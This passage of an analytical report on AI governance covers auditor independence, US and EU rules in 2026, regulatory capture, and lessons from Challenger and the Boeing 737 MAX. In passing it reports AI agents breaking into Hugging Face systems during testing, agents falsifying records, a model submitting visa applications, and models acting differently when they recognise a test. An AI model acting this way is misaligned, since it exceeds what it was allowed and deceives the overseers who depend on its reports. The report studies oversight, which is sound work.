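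Limiting the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client is a common safeguard, but it hardly works in such a small industry. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. If an AI auditor had six equally large developers as clients and no other work, each would supply about 17 per cent. The proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests that the limit might need to be higher, or that auditors could find other kinds of client.

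The paper does not settle who should pay for audits. It suggests insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator, and calls for more research. Several of its authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI or hope to audit it, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in demand for audits. That is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

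### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

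1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements, without warning. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20 per cent.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

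The same auditors often worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out that the new system had merely attracted more honest people. Who chose, paid and checked the auditors affected their reports more than their character did.

Gujarat had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for inaccurate work. But plants still chose their auditors, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of measuring properly. Accreditation and rotation may therefore achieve little if clients can still choose a more lenient auditor.

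Random checks can deter cheating even if most reports go unchecked. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being measured again, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent.

The treated plants got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most, though the researchers have weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. The results may not carry over fully to AI. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, whereas a chimney reading can be checked against a second laboratory's measurement. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants that badly exceeded the limits, so accurate reports had consequences. Random assignment needs a good supply of qualified auditors, which AI does not yet have. Repeating a sample of developers' tests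 would be easier to copy, and Brundage and colleagues include it in their level 2 audits.

### What binds developers in December 2026

| Measure | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and review by the board |
| Access before release | Voluntary on paper | Up to 30 days for the US government |
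| Export controls | Binding | Whatever restrictions the Commerce Department imposes |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow |
| EU AI Act | Binding for models sold in the EU | Assessment and reduction of serious risks, and reports of serious incidents |
| Bills before Congress | None yet | A federal regulator able to block dangerous models |

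Six companies have agreed to deadlines for the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each should form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, and the companies promised only to "aim" for a committee of each board to meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

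The published commitments do not specify how independent the auditor must be, what it may see or whether its findings will be public. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work, the arrangement will closely resemble Gujarat's old system.

The administration's AI task force, which oversees the accord, has also told developers to report incidents. This was its first action, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces it to an Anthropic test in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model submitted visa applications. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

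The access scheme comes from an executive order of 2 June. The government drew up the details in private, and in September a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government treats all developers alike, or what it does when officials are worried about a model.

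Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts both events and describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer that can lose its best products at short notice has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" scheme.

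The EU has clearer rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). As adopted, the Act let the Commission enforce developers' duties for these models from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

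Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires independent outside evaluation unless developers can't find qualified evaluators, an exception that could matter a great deal while the field is so small. Meta had not signed the code by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, though the Act still applies to its models in Europe.

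Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
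- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators placed inside companies would have much better information, but they could also adopt the companies' assumptions, as NASA's engineers came to share Thiokol's view of O-ring erosion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, had headings on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), independent verification and whistleblower protection.

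### Evidence that industry steers AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande (2024) studied capture directly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation or none, and about rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

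| Channel | What it means | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for instance by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
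| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, so they do not measure its influence. Seventeen interviews can identify ways capture might happen, but they cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires showing that a policy would have been different without the companies.

Later work gives reasons to expect capture in AI but does not show that it has happened. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, companies' greater knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that companies influence the research that officials rely on. It cites a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science academics examined had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. Such ties can bias research, but they are so common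 that they do not distinguish a captured policy from a sound one.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for a subtler kind of influence in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Its author searched for widely shared ideas about AI, concentrating on those that relied on familiar visions of progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. This method can show how the industry's ideas appear in debate, but it is less useful for judging how dominant they are, because the author was looking for them.

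Companies also spend heavily on elections, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour more regulation. Anthropic may believe in those rules, expect them to hurt its rivals, or both. Whatever its motive, the industry has no single position for a captured official to serve.

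People move between developers and their overseers in both directions. The UK government describes Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, as both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. The industry employs most of the people who know enough to do these jobs, as NASA also found when it staffed its new safety office in 1986. A complete ban on such moves would therefore leave overseers more dependent on what developers told them. Overseers would lose less expertise with waiting periods and public registers of interests.

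The June executive order is probably the strongest recent candidate for a case of capture. Under a May draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models. According to a consultant quoted by PPC Land, Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The signed order reduced the request to 30 days, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

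This meets much of the strict test, since the policy moved in the industry's direction after the industry objected. It is less clear whether the public lost out. If testers need 60 days on average to find a particular danger, they would find it 78 per cent of the time with 90 days of access and 39 per cent of the time with 30. But a longer wait delays useful products, including tools that defend computer networks, and testers may not need the whole period. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic ten days later also makes it hard to describe the administration as simply serving frontier developers.

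### Cover for developers, or the beginnings of a regulator?

Some campaigners for strict AI rules think outside evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation can prevent harm only if somebody is required to act on a bad result, and usually nobody is. They object that the public has to wait for evaluators to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. A developer can also name respected testers in its system card and look well supervised. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that METR's early work, done under non-disclosure agreements, was not meaningful oversight.

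The critics are right that evaluators have little power, but that doesn't mean evaluators have made regulation less likely. Lawmakers can more easily require outside testing if competent testers already exist, and the EU's code of practice relies on them. Evaluators have also published findings that developers didn't want. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not, and AISI reported Astra's simulated attacks while OpenAI was promoting the model as better aligned. The strongest evidence for the critics would be a developer that used favourable evaluations to defeat a law, or an evaluator that withheld a serious finding to keep its access. Confidential contracts make withheld findings hard to detect.

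Another possibility is supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules under a government agency. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes such a body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body could require experts to test every member's models before release. Developers would fund it, so it could pay market salaries. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

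Such a body would address the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause, since the same rule would bind Anthropic's competitors. It would also probably be legally safer than a private agreement between rivals to slow down. Mark admits that the industry might capture the body, but argues that companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see.

Mark gives too little support for the claim that this model has worked in finance. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, which no AI evaluator can do to a developer. But FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which ran through an advisory business outside their authority. The SEC had authority over the advisory business and also missed the fraud, so direct government regulation did no better in that case.

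FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it, and expelling one hardly affects the market. A similar body for AI developers might have six members, each holding a board seat and supplying a large part of the budget. Independent directors would need a majority on its board, and its funding would have to come from a compulsory levy so that a dissatisfied member could not withhold money.

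## Which features of the NASA case have counterparts in AI development

### How to compare cases without forcing them

Vaughan, the sociologist whose work lies behind most comparisons with Challenger, also described how to make such comparisons. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recommends choosing cases that seem to share a feature but come from different settings. She was already comparing companies, police forces and families when she turned to NASA. A researcher has to explain each case separately before comparing it with others, because it may turn out not to be an example of what the researcher expected. After that, the differences deserve as much attention as the similarities.

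Vaughan chose Challenger as an example of misconduct by an organisation that was not seeking profit. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that three actions she had considered violations had followed NASA's own rules, and she dropped her hypothesis of misconduct.

NASA's language misled outsiders too. Richard Feynman was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster engineers' charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other shuttle parts as well. Under a procedure that dated from before the first flight, engineers took every precaution they could and then judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The phrase alone is therefore weak evidence of complacency, much weaker than the growing damage that engineers described as acceptable. An outsider who reads "very low" or "sufficiently minimize" in an AI developer's report could make the same mistake of inferring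 complacency from the wording alone.

People who know how a decision turned out also choose their evidence differently. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference before the launch, and the presidential commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. The commission had three months to finish and relied on its staff to suggest witnesses, and the staff looked for people who could explain a bad decision.

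Studying only organisations that failed creates a bigger bias. Suppose a researcher examines three disasters and finds schedule pressure in all of them. If 80 per cent of comparable organisations work under such pressure, this would happen 51 per cent of the time even if the pressure made no difference. Now suppose that every organisation that fails had been under pressure, along with 80 per cent of those that don't fail. Finding pressure at a company would then raise an estimated 1 per cent risk of disaster to only about 1.2 per cent. If just 20 per cent of the safe organisations were under pressure, the same finding would raise the estimate to nearly 5 per cent. The safe organisations therefore matter as much as the failures. The night before Challenger's launch, managers made the mistake of comparing the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings and left out the flights without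 damage.

### The argument that NASA's lessons transfer

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case for applying NASA's lessons to AI. They describe four mechanisms by which organisations come to accept growing danger:

- **Production pressure.** Safety work starts to look like friction, and the burden of proof shifts to the people who urge caution.
- **False assurance from prior success.** People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
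- **Structural secrecy.** Hierarchy and the division of labour keep information from those who could act on it, without anyone hiding it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** A regulator and an industry cooperate more and more closely, until trust replaces checking.

Besides Challenger, the paper covers the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there had got used to handling small faults informally. When a relief valve stuck open, their instruments gave conflicting readings, nobody had trained them for that combination of faults, and they misread the state of the reactor.

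Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate together at AI developers, which are young companies whose products are hard to inspect. They do not accuse anyone of bad faith. They argue that disaster can happen even when staff complete every safety procedure, because the drift takes place within the procedures.

They chose their cases for the quality of the records, and accept that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. AI companies are therefore likely to be susceptible too. But the dynamics are also a weaker warning sign, since they apparently occur in airlines and railways, whose passengers seldom die in accidents.

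The evidence from AI is thinner. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers as it did at NASA, and cite four works. Three date from 2018 or earlier, before any frontier developer had published a safety framework. Later cases are mixed. OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date before it had finished testing the model, but its 30-minute rule for security alarms puts the burden on those who want to continue.

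Deviance is also harder to identify in AI development, because it has to be measured against a standard. The original design of the O-ring joint allowed no erosion, so investigators could see how far NASA had moved. AI developers are writing their standards as they go. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because a practice that would break a mature standard becomes the standard instead. They may be right, but outsiders then have little to measure drift against except a developer's own earlier rules.

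The paper also admits that AI failures are more diffuse than eroded rubber, that people in AI worry about these dangers far more openly than NASA did, and that it treats companies and governments as if they drifted in the same way, although they have different incentives. It does not discuss another weakness. Vaughan's method requires explaining a case in detail before fitting it to the pattern, and the paper does this for none of its AI cases, giving the Hugging Face break-in, for example, only two sentences.

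Vaughan's forecast is perhaps the best evidence that such mechanisms can be used to predict anything. In 1996 she warned that NASA was short of money again and that history was repeating itself, and seven years later the agency lost Columbia. But the shuttle flew about 60 more times after her book came out. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as NASA's working engineers had estimated, the chance of another loss was about 45 per cent even if nothing had got worse.

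Roger Boisjoly disliked explanations of this kind. After reading Vaughan's manuscript, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports his objection, since people under commercial pressure did stop a release. But an organisation can readily stop for hazards it recognises and still accept one that leads to disaster. NASA often delayed launches, including Challenger's last flight, which it put off three times, and the flight before it, which it put off seven times. Vaughan notes that the engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay.

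### Whole systems of people and technology

Kroll and colleagues take their whole-system view from the field of systems safety. Researchers in this field hold that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn. People underestimate risk, work under bad incentives, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto users.

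Some of Kroll and colleagues' examples resemble AI companies more closely than NASA does. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and responded by changing core assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. In 2018 an Uber car under automatic control failed to recognise a cyclist and killed them, and prosecutors charged the human safety driver. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a whole system fails. They expect a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice to take the blame in the same way.

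The Hugging Face break-in fits this whole-system approach better than Challenger does. It involved unknown software flaws, a test with some tasks that were probably impossible, training that had rewarded agents for probing other systems, and staff who let the run continue. Changing any one of these might have prevented or limited the damage. Challenger had one bad joint, and a better joint would have saved the crew. Looking at the whole system explains why NASA kept flying with that joint, but NASA still had to fix the joint itself. Similarly, Anthropic found that ordinary product filters would have blocked its three main incidents.

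Kroll and colleagues also deny that AI is new enough to need its own science of safety. They see strange model behaviour as the kind of surprise that complex software has always produced. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents falsified some records is a difficulty for this view, since an O-ring cannot alter its own inspection report. However, systems safety has long treated people, who can falsify records, as parts of a system, so an AI agent may be more like a plant operator in this respect than a piece of hardware.

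The paper is useful on remedies because it also looks at organisations that do well. Large web companies give each service an "error budget", a fixed amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. When a service uses up its budget, the company delays new features. Executives can override the rule, but the company makes this deliberately difficult and reviews the decision afterwards.

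An error budget works largely because leaders agree to the limit before they know which product it will delay. It also depends on outages being frequent enough to count and costing the company money. An AI developer could run a similar budget for near misses, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, but not for catastrophes.

Kroll and colleagues are more doubtful about appointed critics. In experiments, people told to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew their dissent was not genuine. Appointed critics need information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's Stress-Testing team has that influence.

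### Six features compared

| Feature | NASA | AI developers | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider reviewers | Marshall's safety staff answered to the directorate that developed the hardware | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the group that advises them on releases | Close |
| Schedule pressure | A launch date kept planned safety improvements off two Centaur rocket stages | OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into a week | Close |
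| Overruled dissent | Thiokol's executives reversed a formal recommendation to delay | OpenAI put good test scores ahead of testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update | Partial for informal doubts; no known counterpart for a formal recommendation about catastrophic risk |
| Success read as safety | Each safe return with damaged O-rings became a reason to fly again | Google cited an earlier model's tests for an updated Deep Think, but Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk | Partial |
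| Information lost on the way up | Thick files and day-long arguments shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top review, as Vaughan found | Some OpenAI staff saw the agents' messages in May, but the managers who handled incidents missed their importance | Partial |
| Weak outside oversight | The advisory panel inspected rarely and could not stop a launch | Evaluators test by invitation and cannot stop a release, but the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models | Close for evaluators, partial for government |

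The conclusion about whether overruled dissent has a counterpart in AI development is the least certain, because one leaked memo could change it. In the NASA case, outsiders learned the details of the teleconference only after investigators published the agency's internal records.

AI developers also differ from NASA in where information gets lost. NASA's top managers knew too little about the joint, whereas senior people at AI developers seem to know about the general dangers, and more of the loss happens between the company and the public. For example, Anthropic's public risk report was firmer than the private one about how far AI had sped up the company's research, a discrepancy that briefing executives more thoroughly would not fix.

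Schedule pressure can also affect which problems people find time for. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more of his day on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, while the eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". AI developers have a similar reason to fix faults that annoy customers before addressing rare dangers that cost them nothing until somebody is harmed.

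### The differences, and which way they cut

Thiokol's customer, NASA, had its own engineers who could refuse the motor. Businesses that buy AI models mostly want to know whether a model does their work, and few could test it for catastrophic risks. A frontier developer therefore lacks a check that Thiokol had. It also avoids a source of pressure, since NASA's objections in January 1986 helped persuade Thiokol to reverse its recommendation against launching. On balance, this difference makes the AI case worse, because a customer that can refuse a product is valuable even if it once used that position badly.

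Challenger's crew had accepted the dangers of spaceflight, although NASA had not told them everything it knew, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk. This difference is the strongest argument against leaving the decision to developers. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. If the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $0.5 billion and the release looks profitable, even though the expected loss to everybody is $5 billion. Honest internal reviewers would approve the release if they considered only the company's interests.

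AI developers can release a model in stages or withdraw it, whereas nobody can shut down a solid rocket booster once it is burning. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first, and it began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. This difference favours AI developers, with two large exceptions. A company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or once a thief has copied them. Withdrawing a product also does not help when the harm happens during testing, as it did in the 2026 break-ins.

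Staging can also repeat NASA's mistake if a model moves to the next stage unless someone proves it dangerous. That rule wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the model is safe. Barkett and colleagues want each step to require positive evidence of safety, and want the power to halt a model kept separate from the power to release it.

**AI failures are harder to measure.** Engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch. Recklessness and deception have no comparable measure, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so drift is harder to see. But NASA had no readings from the O-rings in flight and could not fly the same mission twice, whereas Anthropic could replay one of its incidents. A developer that keeps good records can learn far more from a near miss than NASA could, which makes poor records harder to excuse.

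Competition gives AI developers a reason to hurry that NASA mostly lacked, but it also has some benefits for safety. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, while NASA had no other shuttle operator to learn from. Kroll and colleagues add that leading AI experts can move to a company they think takes safety more seriously. The pressure to hurry probably has a stronger effect than these benefits, because it is present every day and they depend on companies disclosing their failures.

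NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while leading figures at AI companies have publicly named risks thousands of times higher. This difference somewhat favours the developers, because a worried executive should be easier to warn. But talk of catastrophe could lose its force at a company that puts it in every report, as it did at NASA. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same "catastrophic" category as the booster joint. Vaughan found that routine use had weakened the word, and that engineers who were really worried spoke of having "a bad day" instead.

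### Is the Boeing 737 MAX a better model?

Boeing was a private company with a strong rival, and passengers bore the risk. In those ways it is closer to a frontier developer than NASA is. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

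To compete quickly with the Airbus A320neo, Boeing updated the 737, a design from the 1960s, with new engines. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing let MCAS rely on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

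The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers, a practice it intended for low-risk, well-understood designs. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX (32 per cent) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before final approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87 per cent). In a company survey that month, 39 per cent of the employees who did this work said they had experienced "undue pressure".

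In 2016, at least one of those employees raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and MCAS switching on repeatedly, both of which contributed to the crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to. His position resembled that of a safety tester at an AI company, whose employer decides what outsiders hear.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's failure regulatory capture. It had better grounds for this than anyone has had in NASA's case, because the FAA was separate from the company it regulated and its managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. If the experts were right that those designs broke the rules, the managers' decisions meet much of Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture, since Boeing had asked for those decisions.

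But neither decision caused the crashes. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS. Boeing had planned to describe the software as part of an older system, partly to avoid closer scrutiny, and it did not tell the FAA about a test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction, although federal guidelines assumed four. Withholding information from a regulator is different from capturing it and has a different remedy. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were at fault.

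NASA is the more useful case for judging a developer's internal decisions today, because the Challenger hearings show in unusual detail how managers overruled a warning. Boeing is clearly the better model for delegated oversight, and it will become more relevant as governments come to rely on tests that developers run or auditors that developers hire. The Boeing case suggests that a regulator should decide in advance which checks it will never delegate, and require the company's reviewers to report serious concerns directly to it. However, the FAA had decades of crash investigations and detailed standards to draw on, whereas an AI regulator could delegate badly because nobody yet knows which checks matter most.

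The FAA's later dealings with Boeing offer a more hopeful precedent. After the second 737 MAX crash, the agency took over the final safety check of every new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did these checks in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA decided to let Boeing certify all new aircraft of both models itself again (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

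These checks concern finished aircraft, not new designs, and the two sets of inspectors could have missed the same faults. Still, the method is a sensible way to judge how far to trust an insider reviewer. A government tester and a developer could each run the same evaluations on the same model without seeing the other's results. The government would then rely on the developer only for the kinds of test where their results had agreed.

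### Questions to put to a developer

A useful question is hard for a careless company to answer well. "Do you take safety seriously?" is too easy, and so is "Do you have a review board?", since NASA had several. The questions below are mostly about dates, counts and reporting lines, so a developer could answer them without revealing how its models work. Outsiders should also put them to developers with no known incidents, so that they have something to compare the bad answers with.

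| Question | The case behind it | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How often have reviewers advised against a release, and what happened next? | Thiokol's reversed recommendation | A full list of recommendations and decisions, with the written reply to each objection, checked by an auditor |
| 2. Who can delay a release without permission from the people responsible for shipping it? | NASA's safety offices | Reporting lines, budgets and terms of appointment, and the dates on which someone used the power |
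| 3. Which results would have stopped this model, and when did you decide that? | The shifting limit for O-ring erosion | Pass marks with dates earlier than the tests, and a record of every later change |
| 4. How long did testers have the final version, and which planned tests did they drop? | The week of testing for GPT-4o | The original test plan beside the logs of what testers actually ran |
| 5. Which of your safety evidence comes from an earlier model? | Google's updated Deep Think | Results for both models on the same tests, with a reason for each test not repeated |
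| 6. What did the testers write that the decision-makers or the public did not see? | The charts that left out Thiokol's warning about cold | The testers' report, the executives' briefing and the system card, compared by someone outside the company |
| 7. Which warnings did you close in the past year, and has anyone looked at them together? | The unassembled O-ring data; the agents' messages at OpenAI | The log of incidents and false alarms, with an outsider re-examining a random sample |
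| 8. What may your outside evaluators see, publish and stop? | The 737 MAX concerns that never reached the FAA | The contracts, the length of access, a list of deletions from each report, and a direct line to a regulator |
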